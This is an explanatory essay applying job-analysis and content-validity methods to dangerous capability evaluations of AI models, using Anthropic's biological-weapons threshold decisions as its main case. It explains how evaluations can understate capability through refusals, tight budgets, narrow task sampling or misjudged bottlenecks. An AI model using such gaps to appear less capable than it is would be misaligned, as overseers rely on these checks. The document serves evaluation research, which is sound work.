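# Occupational task analysis and the content validity of dangerous capability evaluations

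## What a dangerous capability evaluation claims and what content validity requires

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, work that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests before they release a model and use the results to help decide which safeguards it needs and who may use it. Each test samples only some of the work that a real attack would take, and the developer draws a conclusion about the rest.

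People who write hiring tests and licensing exams have the same problem as people who write dangerous capability evaluations. A three-hour exam cannot contain everything a nurse does, so its writers have to show that the tasks they chose represent the whole job. Content validity is the degree to which a test's tasks are a relevant and representative sample of the domain, which is the full set of tasks the score should support a conclusion about. To find out what belongs in the domain, test writers carry out a job analysis, a systematic study of what people do in a job and what they need to do it.

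### One threshold and the tests behind it

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts biology tests for AI by what they measure. Some test what a model knows, often with multiple-choice questions. Others give it research tasks, such as troubleshooting a laboratory method. Refusal tests measure whether a model will answer, and uplift studies measure how much better people do with a model than with other resources.

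Developers compare evaluation results with thresholds in their own safety policies. Marshall and colleagues reported that by July 2026 OpenAI had classed GPT-5.5 as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro below its critical level for biological and chemical weapons, but at the alert threshold that precedes it. These classifications affect who can use a model. Anthropic announced one underlying model under two names in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, but organisations have to apply for Mythos.

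Anthropic's policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute" for experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier, so that a well-resourced team could get from design to deployment without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists.

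In September 2026 Anthropic published its evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. The main results were these:

| What Anthropic tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks | 0.81 and 0.87, where Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as notable |
| Virology Capabilities Test (questions with images) | 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221 |
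| DNA synthesis screening test | Met all five criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens |
| RNA sequence modelling and design | Above the 75th percentile of 57 human participants on design, above the 90th on prediction |
| Scenarios that biology experts developed with the model | Median uplift rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| Scenarios that three chemistry experts developed with the model | Two experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist; the third gave it 0 |
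| Exercise in defending a crop against an engineered pathogen | Graders could not reliably tell generalist biologists' plans from specialists' |

Anthropic concluded from this that the model may have CB-1 capabilities, and treats it as though it does. It also concluded that the model does not reach CB-2, because its novel ideas are weak, its strategic judgment and technical calibration are poor, and it makes mistakes that take real expertise to catch.

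The automated scores do little to support the CB-2 conclusion. Anthropic assigned two automated tests to that threshold. One is the RNA task, and the other asks the model to predict whether altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble. Both concern how a biological sequence relates to its function, whereas the definition of CB-2 also covers validation, formulation and dissemination. Anthropic calls the RNA task a "necessary but insufficient" indicator, and the model did as well on it as strong human candidates. The case that the model falls short of the threshold comes almost entirely from experts who worked with it and described where it failed.

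In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers objected that Anthropic's conclusion depended heavily on a few subjective expert ratings, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of them. The reviewers guessed that there may have been fewer than ten experts, but still thought the conclusion was probably right.

### Why "cannot" is harder to show than "can"

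If the scoring is sound, a high score shows that a model can do the tasks in the test, but not whether it can do the other tasks that an attack would need. A low score shows that the model failed those tasks on that occasion, but developers often want to conclude from it that the model lacks the dangerous capability altogether.

That broader conclusion is called an inability argument. It is one of three arguments that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable, typically rely on for advanced AI, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Control arguments hold that safeguards would prevent harm, alignment arguments hold that the model is unlikely to attempt it, and inability arguments hold that the model could not do it. An inability argument therefore covers every relevant task in the domain,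 including those the test leaves out.

Suppose a domain has 20 tasks and a model can do four of them. A tester who draws five tasks at random has about a 28% chance of seeing the model fail all five. With ten tasks, the chance drops to about 4%. These figures hold only for random draws. If the tester picks tasks because a computer can grade them, and a computer can't grade the four the model can do, adding more computer-gradable tasks will never reveal those four.

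A small test can support a large "cannot" in one case, when every route to the harm passes through a step that neither the model nor its user can manage. Failure at that step is then enough. Anthropic's reasoning on CB-2 is roughly of this kind. Its *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, again ruled out CB-2, partly because the model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that good judgment is indispensable to the work and that a well-resourced team could not provide it from its own staff. No test score can establish these assumptions, so someone who knows the work has to judge whether they are true.

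### Content validity in hiring law

Content validity is easy to confuse with face validity and criterion evidence. A test has face validity if it appears to measure what it should. A hacking puzzle with a command line and a vulnerable server may convince an onlooker because it looks like an attack, even if nobody has compared it with a list of what attackers do. Criterion evidence shows that test scores correlate with an outcome measured outside the test, such as supervisors' ratings a year later for a hiring test, or how people fare in a real laboratory with the model's help for a biology test. A test can have any one of these properties without the others, and psychologists disagree about whether good content validity predicts performance at all.

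US employment law made content validity a working standard. In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* in the Code of Federal Regulations to set out how an employer may justify a hiring test that screens out one group more than another. An employer can defend a test by its content to the extent that the test is "a representative sample of the content of the job". To do so, the employer needs a job analysis that identifies the important work behaviours and their relative importance. The eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of the Code, still showed the guidelines in force in June 2026.

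The Guidelines also limit the strategy. A test of knowledge or skill need not sample the whole job, but then the employer has to define the knowledge or skill in terms of observable work and show that the job requires it. The less a test resembles the work in its content, setting and product, the more the employer needs other evidence. Employers may not use content alone to defend tests of general traits such as intelligence, aptitude, leadership and judgment. They also may not use it to defend tests of what a new employee would learn on the job.

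The Guidelines do not bind AI developers, but their standard of evidence raises a problem for the CB-2 verdict, which depends heavily on a finding of poor strategic judgment. The Guidelines list judgment among the traits that a sample of tasks cannot establish by itself, so an employer who claimed that applicants lacked it would need criterion evidence. The rule about learning on the job also has a rough parallel, since a model's failure at something its user could learn in an afternoon provides little reassurance.

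### Messick's two faults and Kane's chain

The psychologist Samuel Messick described two basic ways in which a test can go wrong. The first is construct under-representation, in which the test leaves out important parts of what it is supposed to measure. The second is that something the test isn't supposed to measure affects the scores. This often makes the test harder, as when a mathematics test is so wordy that poor readers fail it, but it can also make the test too easy.

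Irrelevant difficulty is especially hazardous in dangerous capability evaluations because it makes a model look safer than it is. A model that refuses to answer scores zero whatever it knows, so Anthropic ran its expert exercises and CB-1 tests largely on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training. Even that version occasionally refused. Tight budgets can also lower scores. In the RNA task, the human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). The outside reviewers estimated that the humans' resources would cost two to ten times as much as the model's, and they suspected that the model could have scored higher with more resources.

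Irrelevant easiness has the opposite effect. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test in which a model has to find a security flaw in a piece of code. The model may remember the solution if the flaw was in its training data, and if not, it may still find the flaw described online. Cutting off the internet stops the model from looking up the answer, but real attackers have internet access, so a tester who removes one of Messick's faults can easily introduce the other.

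Another measurement theorist, Michael Kane, treated validity as an argument made up of four inferences. The first goes from what the test-taker did to a score, the second from that score to the expected score over all tasks of the same kind, the third from that expected score to performance in the real domain, and the fourth from that performance to a decision. Each inference needs its own support, and strong support for one does not make up for weak support for another.

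In the DNA synthesis screening test, Anthropic doubts the first link because the automatic grader may reject some valid answers and pass some designs that would not work biologically. The second link runs from ten pathogens to all the others that might matter. The third runs from a design to results in the laboratory, and Anthropic is also increasingly concerned that the scores are not a meaningful guide to those results. It plans to retire the test. Content validity mostly concerns the second and third links, where a sample has to represent something larger.

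### The same questions in AI evaluation

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) brought this vocabulary to AI testing systematically. Its running example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. From this, one might conclude that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it has reached the level of a human expert in mathematical reasoning. The second conclusion goes much further beyond the same evidence, so it needs much more support. The textbook claim is about a criterion, which one can measure directly, whereas mathematical reasoning is a construct, an abstract quality that one can measure only through indicators.

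Of the five kinds of validity in Salaudeen and colleagues' framework, two matter most here. An evaluation has content validity if it covers all relevant cases. It has construct validity if it captures all components of the construct and only those, a condition that rules out both of Messick's faults. Messick treated content as one aspect of construct validity, but Salaudeen and colleagues separate the two so that a tester can work on whichever one a given claim depends on.

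They also argue against discarding imperfect tests. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, may support a narrow claim even if it fails to support a broad one. The RNA result is good evidence that Mythos 5.1 can do a short sequence-design exercise about as well as leading job candidates in the field, but weak evidence that it could replace a world-leading weapons specialist. This difference matters to governments because the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

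Gekker and colleagues, who worked at the security company Pattern Labs, want the designer of a security evaluation to settle four things before writing any tasks: which decision the results will inform, which threats matter for that decision, which capabilities those threats depend on, and at what level each capability becomes dangerous. In their worked example, an official has to decide whether to allow a model that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official worries only about insiders, so the list of capabilities excludes general programming, which the insiders can already do, and scouting the target from outside. The remaining capability is moving from one machine to another inside a network without detection.

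Gekker and colleagues tell designers to concentrate on bottlenecks, the hardest parts of the work and whatever would let an attacker operate at scale, rather than to sample the work representatively. A test built this way can be short and still informative if the threat analysis is right. If the analysts have misjudged where the bottleneck is, the test underrepresents the construct, which is Messick's first fault, and no one can detect this from the scores.

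They also ask for thresholds that experts can agree on, fixed before anyone sees the results. Current practice falls well short of that. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, and every developer got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depended on words like "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) made a similar complaint about Claude Mythos 5.2, agreeing that the model was below the CB-2 threshold but wanting to know what result would have put it above. In one exercise, no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic had not said whether a 5 or an 8 would have changed its conclusion.

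The thresholds also change. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in an online tracker of company policies, CB-2 used to be about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy changed it to replacing a world-leading specialist. Anthropic described this as a clarification, but it changes what a test should sample. The help that an ordinary team of experts needs differs from the work a top specialist contributes, so a test that sampled the first well might sample the second badly.

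A developer may be unable to tell whether its evaluation covers all the relevant cases, a check that Salaudeen and colleagues recommend, because nobody has written down what the cases are. Employers rarely have this problem. For ordinary occupations, they can consult O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs and their tasks, and for cybersecurity work, the NICE Framework, a federal list of work roles. How did the people who compiled these lists decide what to include and what counted as a single task, and could anyone do the same for work that its practitioners hide?

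## How occupational task lists are made

Job analysts build a task list by watching people work, asking them about it, and then checking the result with a much larger group. This depends on workers cooperating, as nurses and network engineers usually do. The two main public lists in the United States, O\*NET and the NICE Framework, describe lawful work. Anyone who uses them to judge a test of whether an AI model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons needs to know how the lists were made and what they leave out.

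### From paperwork to a survey

An analyst usually starts with documents, such as job descriptions, training manuals and safety procedures, and then watches the work. Watching reveals more about a crane operator's job than a programmer's, so the analyst next interviews supervisors about what the job should include and workers about what they do each day. The analyst may also ask about critical incidents, which are occasions when something a worker did or failed to do decided whether the work succeeded. These accounts can reveal rare tasks that the analyst would be unlikely to see during a visit.

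The analyst drafts task statements from these notes. Each is one sentence that says what a worker does, to what, and usually for what purpose. A suitable statement for a nurse would be "Changes surgical dressings to prevent infection." "Cares for patients" is too broad because it covers most of the job, and "opens the dressing packet" is too narrow to be worth testing. The analyst has a lot of freedom between those extremes, and how finely they divide the tasks affects every later count. If a list has 20 tasks and a test covers one, its coverage is 5%. If another analyst splits that task into four, the list has 23 tasks and the same test covers four, or 17%.

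A panel of experts, often experienced workers, then reviews the draft, merges duplicates and adds tasks the analyst missed. In a faster method called DACUM, short for "developing a curriculum", the panel writes the list itself in two or three days.

The last step is a survey in which each worker says whether each task on the list is part of the job, how often it comes up and how important it is. In some surveys, workers also say how bad a mistake would be, or whether a new employee must be able to do the task on the first day. The first-day question matters because of the federal hiring guidelines' rule about learning on the job.

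A task's ratings for frequency and importance often differ. A nurse on a quiet ward may go years without restarting a patient's heart, but a licensing exam should still cover resuscitation. Test writers therefore need a rule for combining the ratings when they decide how much of an exam to give each task.

The survey works well for identifying trivial tasks on the list, but much less well for finding tasks that the analyst and the panel forgot. If the panel overlooks part of the job, the list will omit it, and even a test that samples the list faithfully will under-represent the job.

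### O\*NET's unit and its levels

O\*NET replaced the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, whose 1991 edition described more than 12,000 titles. Trained analysts gathered information for the dictionary by visiting work sites, interviewing workers and watching them, according to *The Content Model* (2010), a chapter of the National Research Council's review of O\*NET. Critics complained that the dictionary's task descriptions were too specific to each title to give a common language for comparing jobs. In 1990 the secretary of labor convened an advisory panel, which recommended a new system. Its developers put more weight on descriptors that apply to every occupation, such as abilities and general work activities.

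The unit in O\*NET is the occupation, which is broader than a job. "Commercial aircraft pilot", the National Research Council's example, is one occupation even though the jobs within it differ by type of organisation, aircraft and business. Grouping jobs this way lets O\*NET collect data on a manageable number of occupations (923), but each entry has to represent everyone in the occupation, whatever their employer or speciality.

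Each occupation has its own task statements. Above them are three levels of work activity that occupations share. Each detailed work activity covers several task statements and belongs to exactly one intermediate activity, which in turn belongs to exactly one of 41 general activities. O\*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs*, the documentation for the file that connects these levels, reports 2,087 detailed activities.

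### One entry from top to bottom

O\*NET OnLine's *Information Security Analysts* lists 11 tasks with importance scores from 0 to 100. The top score, 85, goes to making plans to protect computer files and to meet emergency data processing needs. O\*NET converts the scores from a five-point scale, on which 85 corresponds to an average rating of 4.4. Keeping up with reports of computer viruses scores 81, assessing risks and testing systems 78, and talking to people who have broken the security rules 76. Training users scores lowest, at 70.

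One of these tasks leads up through the levels like this:

| Level | Entry | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Task statement | Encrypting data transmissions and putting up firewalls (importance 80) | This occupation only |
| Detailed activity | Implement security measures for computer or information systems | Similar tasks, including some in other occupations |
| Intermediate activity | Same wording as the detailed activity | 15 occupations; also takes in making backups |
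| General activity | Working with Computers (importance 93) | Rated for occupations of every kind |

O\*NET OnLine lists the occupation's ten detailed activities but doesn't match them to tasks, so the first step up in the table matches a task to an activity by wording. The two upper steps come from Singulariki's *Implement security measures for computer or information systems*, a page on an independent site that republishes O\*NET data.

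Grouping tasks into broader activities loses a lot of information. At the top level, setting up a firewall and filling in a spreadsheet count as the same activity. That may be fine for career advice, but it can make a test's coverage look far better than it is. A benchmark consisting only of spreadsheet exercises would touch the general activity that matters most to information security analysts without including any security work. A coverage figure for O\*NET therefore means little unless readers know which level the researchers counted at.

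### Where the ratings come from and how old they are

O\*NET gets its task ratings from people who do the work, whom it reaches through their employers, and from occupational experts. The ratings cover importance, frequency and relevance (whether the task is part of the job). O\*NET's *What's New?* records that release 31.0, in August 2026, included new task ratings for 205 occupations. After that release, 912 occupations had at least some data from workers or experts.

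O\*NET renews these data slowly. Release 29.0 included new data of this kind for 101 occupations, according to O\*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance*, and release 31.0 for 208. If O\*NET adds one such batch a year, covering all 912 occupations would take about nine years at the first rate and just over four at the second.

O\*NET counts all 923 occupations as updated in every year from 2022 to 2025, but an occupation can count as updated without any change to its task list. The update may be a new list of software from job advertisements, or ratings of personal qualities that an AI system helped to produce.

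People can also decline to answer. O\*NET's *Supporting Statement Part A* (2024), written for the federal office that approves government surveys, proposed experiments with incentives for employers, workers and experts. The aim was to test whether these would raise response rates and reduce nonresponse bias, the distortion that arises when people who decline differ from those who answer.

The National Research Council also examined the database's design. It warned that every use of O\*NET suffers if the descriptors omit important features of occupations or include irrelevant ones, faults that closely resemble Messick's two. It found that neither the advisory panel nor the developers had properly explained why they chose their broad areas. The panel's scheme was therefore open to the criticism that it included whatever specialists were discussing at the time.

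Raters judge both how important an ability is and what level of it a job requires. The reviewers also thought that the scales and the raters' frame of reference needed more research, and they made the same criticism of the other groups of descriptors. The definitions of abilities are very brief, and some take considerable expertise in psychology to understand, although the advisory panel had asked for descriptions free of difficult technical terms. Task statements are easier to understand because they use terms that people in the job know, such as "firewall" for a security analyst. This is a reason to prefer them to the broader descriptors when checking what a test contains.

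### The NICE Framework and the roles that left it

O\*NET lists 11 tasks for information security analysts. The NICE Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains, lists 962 for cybersecurity work as a whole. NIST's *Getting Started with the NICE Framework* defines a task as "an activity that is directed toward the achievement of organizational objectives". In the framework, knowledge is a set of concepts that a person can retrieve from memory, and a skill is the capacity to perform an observable action. Tasks make up work roles, which are groups of work that a person or team is responsible for. A work role is not a job or an occupation, so one employee may fill several.

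NIST develops roles with subject-matter experts and has released drafts for public comment. Unlike O\*NET, the framework does not rate its 962 tasks by importance and frequency, so a test writer has to ask someone which tasks matter most.

The framework first appeared in 2017, and NIST's *Change Logs* list four numbered versions since March 2024. The counts for three of them are:

| | 1.0.0 (March 2024) | 2.0.0 (March 2025) | 2.2.0 (April 2026) |
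|---|---|---|---|
| Categories of roles | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Work roles | 52 | 41 | 42 |
| Tasks | 1,084 | 942 | 962 |
| Knowledge statements | 640 | 631 | 693 |
| Skill statements | 556 | 538 | 556 |

Some changes are minor cleanup. In the April 2026 version, NIST deleted "Skill in allocating resources" as overly broad, along with a task about success metrics that duplicated another and appeared in no role (*NICE Framework Components v2.2.0*, 2026). That version also added a role concerning security risks in supply chains.

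NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.0.0* (2025) lists 12 roles that were removed in March 2025, including the framework's plainly offensive work. Seven were in the Cyberspace Effects category and five were in Cyberspace Intelligence. Among the Cyberspace Effects roles, Exploitation Analysis involved penetrating targeted networks with all authorised resources and techniques, and Cyberspace Operations included carrying out operations on networks when directed.

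NIST's reason was that these roles fall under the parts of US law that govern military and intelligence operations, whereas the NICE Framework is for general use in government, business and education. The Department of Defense keeps the roles in its own *Cyber Workforce Framework* (DCWF), which has 74 roles in seven groups. In April 2025 the department's *DCWF Readiness Bulletin* announced the 74th, an offensive role called Red Team Specialist. A red team plays the attacker to test defences.

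The NICE Framework has not included military cyberattack roles since 2025, so the older version is more informative for a researcher defining the domain of a cyberattack capability test. Several of the 12 removed roles cover planning operations, choosing and studying targets, translating foreign-language material, coordinating with partners and assessing whether an operation worked, rather than breaking into systems. A benchmark of hacking puzzles leaves out most of this work, even if every puzzle is realistic.

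### What a list of lawful work cannot supply

Of the occupations in O\*NET, penetration testing is probably the closest to an attacker's work. Organisations hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. O\*NET OnLine's *Penetration Testers* lists 22 tasks, and documenting findings has the highest importance score, 96. Writing audit reports scores 90, and attempting to gain access to networks, web applications or computers scores 84. Developing tests that exploit weaknesses in devices scores 71, slightly less than updating corporate policies.

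These scores make sense for penetration testers, whose clients are paying for the report. A criminal has no client and no interest in corporate policy, so a test that gave each task its O\*NET weight would cover a good deal of paperwork and too little breaking into systems. It would also omit tasks that penetration testers don't need to do because they have permission, such as avoiding arrest or laundering a ransom.

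The ratings are also averages, sometimes over few people. Nearly all the published percentages on penetration testers' working conditions are multiples of one-twentieth or one-nineteenth, which suggests that about 20 people answered. Even a much larger survey would still describe ordinary practice. If one tester in 20 can find a kind of flaw that nobody has seen before, and the other 19 say this isn't part of their job, the task looks marginal on average, even though that one person's work may be exactly what a dangerous capability evaluation should test. An average over an occupation can't describe the specialists that Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is about.

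The process is also slow. The May 2026 release used task statements for penetration testers that analysts had written in 2020, according to *Data sources for Penetration Testers*, a page on the government careers site My Next Move. An earlier copy of the O\*NET OnLine entry listed the tasks without importance scores and carried a notice that data collection was under way. The scores had appeared by October 2026, about six years after the statements were written, and none of the 22 tasks mentions AI.

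Some of the material on information security analysts is older still. A September 2012 copy of O\*NET's *Information Security Analysts* contains the task about reviewing security violations in the same words as today. None of the 11 tasks mentions cloud computing, although the software list on the same page, which O\*NET updates from job advertisements, includes several Amazon cloud products. The Labor Department seems aware that the system needs work. In July 2026 it asked the public for ideas on modernising O\*NET, according to the National Career Development Association's *U.S. DOL seeks input to inform modernization efforts for CareerOneStop and O\*NET* (2026).

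Even if the ratings were perfect and new, the lists would still group tasks by occupation. An occupation is a bundle of tasks that employers find convenient to give to one kind of worker, and nobody organises an attack around those bundles. A serious attack may need a few tasks from each of several occupations, done in a particular order, with each step depending on the last. O\*NET and the NICE Framework both list tasks without that order, so a tester can't use them to identify the bottleneck, the step on which Gekker and colleagues want security evaluations to concentrate.

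### The case for using the lists anyway

Much of what an attacker does is also part of lawful jobs, and the March 2025 revision shows roughly how much. NIST counted 789 task, knowledge and skill statements associated with the 12 military and intelligence roles it removed, but withdrew 275 of them. It kept the other 514, about two-thirds, because other parts of the framework used them or because it thought they might be useful outside those roles. This figure somewhat overstates the overlap in tasks, since it includes general knowledge and skills and some statements that no current role uses.

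The US cybersecurity agency CISA has a page for the task *Perform authorized penetration testing on enterprise network assets*. The page used to list the task under two roles, the defensive Vulnerability Analysis and the offensive Exploitation Analysis. A later version lists only the defensive role. The task hadn't changed, but Exploitation Analysis was no longer in the framework.

Another advantage of the lists is that AI developers didn't write them. A developer that defines the domain itself can, without meaning to, define it as whatever its tests already cover. Outsiders can check a benchmark against a public list that predates it and see, for instance, that a cyber benchmark has no tasks on gathering information about a target. Omitting lawful work that attackers also need is good evidence of a gap, but a benchmark that covers every relevant task on the list may still miss the work that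 only attackers do.

A researcher could also combine the two lists, taking finer tasks from NICE and ratings from O\*NET. NIST's page of current *NICE Framework* versions links to a crosswalk between them that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology maintains. But the crosswalk matches roles to occupations, so it doesn't provide ratings for individual NICE tasks. The researcher would still have to collect those from people who know the work.

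O\*NET consults occupational experts as well as workers, and an analyst studying attacks or other hidden work can likewise consult investigators, defenders and scientists instead of the people who do it. Expert panels have drawn up task lists for biological threats in this way. Their members mostly know the harmful work at second hand, so these panels have no real substitute for the survey step, in which a large number of practitioners correct a small panel's account of the job.

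## How a task list becomes a test plan

Test writers use the rated task list to draw up a test plan, also called a blueprint, which sets how much of the test covers each part of the domain. They combine each task's ratings into a single weight, group similar tasks, and add up the weights in each group to get its share of the test. Then they write questions to fill those shares, and experts check each question against the task it should cover.

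### Frequent tasks and grave ones

Suppose a nursing exam covers only three tasks, and nurses have rated each one from 1 to 5. Taking blood pressure gets 5 for frequency and 3 for importance, changing dressings gets 4 and 3, and restarting a patient's heart gets 1 and 5. The share of the exam that goes to resuscitation depends on how the test writers combine the ratings (percentages are rounded):

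| Rule | Taking blood pressure | Changing dressings | Restarting a heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency alone | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Frequency × importance | 47% | 38% | 16% |
| Frequency + importance | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| Importance alone | 27% | 27% | 45% |

Multiplying the ratings gives resuscitation only slightly more weight than frequency alone does. That would suit a test of how well someone handles an ordinary week, but not a licensing exam, which has to cover emergencies. Dangerous capability evaluations are more like the licensing exam, because how often attackers perform a step hardly matters if the attack fails without it.

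Rating scales also compress the differences between tasks. A task rated 5 for importance counts for less than twice as much as one rated 3, even if a mistake in the first kills someone and a mistake in the second means repeating a reading. Test writers can compensate by including at least one question on every task above a certain importance, however rare the task is.

The choice of rule matters because the most frequent tasks often aren't the most important. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić et al., 2026) surveyed 410 employees about 18 work activities adapted from O\*NET. Using a computer took the most time, nearly 16 hours a week, but ranked fifth for importance. Checking, which includes inspecting products and documents, took about 10 hours and ranked third.

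Prunty and colleagues produced the importance ranking by having each person choose and rank five activities. The top choice earned five points, the fifth earned one, and activities left out earned nothing. Averaging these points hides specialised work, as O\*NET's averages do. An activity that one person in 20 put first and nobody else chose would average 0.25 points, less than any activity in the study.

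### The Navy radio operator's job

The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) follows the job of a Navy radioman in a first term of service from its task list to a hands-on test. The test was part of a project in which the US armed services measured job performance, partly to find out whether the military entrance exam predicted it.

The Navy's researchers compiled a list of 124 tasks. Sixteen experts sorted 124 cards, one for each task, into piles of similar work and labelled the piles. The researchers then applied factor analysis, a statistical method for finding clusters, to the similarities between tasks, which gave them four groups. If the Navy had simply given each group a share of the test in proportion to its number of tasks, a 15-task test would have looked like this:

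| Group | Tasks on the list | Share by count | Tasks on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing and processing messages | 69 | 55.6% | 8 |
| Setting up equipment | 23 | 18.5% | 3 |
| Maintaining equipment | 21 | 16.9% | 3 |
| Handling secure messages | 11 | 8.9% | 1 |

Like coverage figures, these shares depend on how finely the analysts divided the work. If they had split each task for handling secure messages into two, that group's share would have risen from 9% to 16%.

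The Navy chose tasks by criticality instead. Its researchers surveyed a random sample of 1,042 radiomen and experts, and 53% returned usable answers. The survey covered how important each task was to the mission, how much of the time people performed it, how complicated it was and how often they got it wrong. The researchers picked the tasks with the highest average ratings, while making sure the selection ranged across the four groups. They also considered practical matters, such as whether the equipment was available. Experts then reviewed the selection and replaced four of the 15 tasks.

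This definition of criticality included time spent, which gave common tasks an advantage over rare ones. In the radio job, importance and frequency were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.07), so leaving out time could have produced quite a different test.

The National Research Council compared the tasks the Navy chose with what random draws from the full list would have produced. (Its calculations use 22 chosen tasks, although its description of the procedure gives 15.) The chosen tasks had an average importance of 3.54, against 3.42 for the full list, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Their average frequency was 3.53, against 3.00, a difference much less likely to arise by chance. On average, 60% of radiomen had performed each chosen task, compared with 36% for tasks on the full list.

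The council measured these gaps in standard errors. A standard error is the typical distance between a random sample's average and the average for the whole job. The council considered a sample of tasks unrepresentative if the gap was more than two standard errors. The gap in the share of radiomen who had performed the tasks was about five, and it was still above three after the council allowed for the four groups.

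A procedure for finding critical tasks had favoured common ones. The council thought frequent tasks come to mind more easily, so a selection full of them seems representative to the people making it. It suggested grouping the tasks by frequency as well as content before sampling, so that the sample would represent rare tasks fairly.

### Choosing on purpose or at random

The Navy's researchers picked tasks deliberately because a small random sample might miss something essential. A military job can have as many as 800 tasks, and a tester has time for 15 to 30 of them in a six- to eight-hour session. Congress was also watching the project, and most of the project's researchers thought officials would reject a test that didn't look like the job.

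The National Research Council nevertheless preferred to draw tasks at random within each group. Only random sampling lets a tester calculate a margin of error for the whole job, and the odds given earlier for a model failing every sampled task also assume it. Experts may choose the tasks they have supervised most recently, and expert panels in the Army and Navy disagreed substantially about which tasks were critical. The Marine Corps was the only service to adopt random sampling.

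The council also proposed a compromise in which a computer would draw many random samples of tasks and discard those that were unrepresentative in importance, frequency or difficulty. Experts could then veto some of the remaining samples, perhaps 10%, and the computer would pick one of the rest at random. The council admitted that the exact margin of error might be hard to work out. But a task that nobody on the panel thought important would still have some chance of appearing, whereas it would have none if designers tested only the bottlenecks they had identified, as Gekker and colleagues recommend for security evaluations.

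Random sampling can't select tasks that the testers remove before the draw. All the services cut tasks involving live fire because of danger or cost, although the Marine Corps kept one. The Navy and Air Force had people explain how they would do some jet engine work instead of doing it, since a mistake could ruin an engine. The council accepted that some cuts were necessary but warned that they could seriously compromise a test. Its example was a grenade launcher test that covers everything except whether the soldier can hit the target. Evaluations for biological weapons have a similar gap, because testers can't ethically have anyone build and use one.

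### Eight experts or nine

Once the writers have drafted questions, experts judge whether each one belongs in the test. In 1975 the psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed a simple way to count their votes. Each expert rates a question as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If n of N experts call it essential, its content validity ratio is:

(n − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is −1 if no expert calls the question essential, 0 if exactly half do, and 1 if all do. With ten experts, eight "essential" votes give (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6, and nine give (9 − 5)/5 = 0.8.

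Lawshe published a table of minimum values that his colleague Lowell Schipper had calculated. The values are meant to be high enough that experts voting by coin toss would reach them no more than 5% of the time. For ten experts the minimum is 0.62, so a question needs at least nine votes to pass.

Wilson, Pan and Schumsky (2012), in *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio*, could not reproduce Schipper's table. Their minimum for ten experts was 0.52, so eight votes were enough to pass. Their two-tailed value was 0.62, so they suspected that Schipper had used a two-tailed test, which is stricter and also allows for unusually low agreement.

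Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, defended the original. Ten coin tosses produce eight or more heads 5.5% of the time and nine or more 1.1% of the time, so eight votes narrowly miss the 5% standard. The lowest ratio that meets it is therefore 0.8. Wilson and colleagues had approximated the coin tosses with a bell curve, but without the usual correction for the fact that votes come in whole numbers. With the correction, the formula gives (1.645 × √10 + 1)/10 = 0.62, which is Schipper's figure. (The 1.645 marks off the top 5% of the bell curve.)

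Both explanations of Schipper's table give 0.62 for ten experts, but they give different values for larger panels. For 40 experts, the corrected formula gives 0.285 and the two-tailed test gives 0.31. Schipper's table has 0.29, so Ayre and Scally seem to be right, and a panel of ten needs nine votes. A panel of seven or fewer has to be unanimous.

Even a correct table only shows that the experts agreed more than they would by chance. The ratio also applies to one question at a time, so every question on a test could pass while half the domain had no questions. And because the ratio depends on a majority, it can discard rare knowledge, just as an average does. If three of ten experts know of an unusual method that makes a task essential and the other seven have never heard of it, the ratio is −0.4 and the question is dropped.

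### How much raters agree

The weights in a test plan are based on people's judgments, so it matters whether other people would have given similar ratings. *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability* (Dierdorff and Wilson, 2003) combined 299 estimates from 46 studies, using a scale from 0 (raters' scores are unrelated) to 1 (their scores rise and fall together perfectly). Agreement between raters averaged 0.77 for specific tasks, such as cleaning teeth with a water pick, but 0.61 for general activities, such as supervising other people's work. For tasks, ratings of importance were more consistent (0.77) than ratings of frequency (0.70) or difficulty (0.63).

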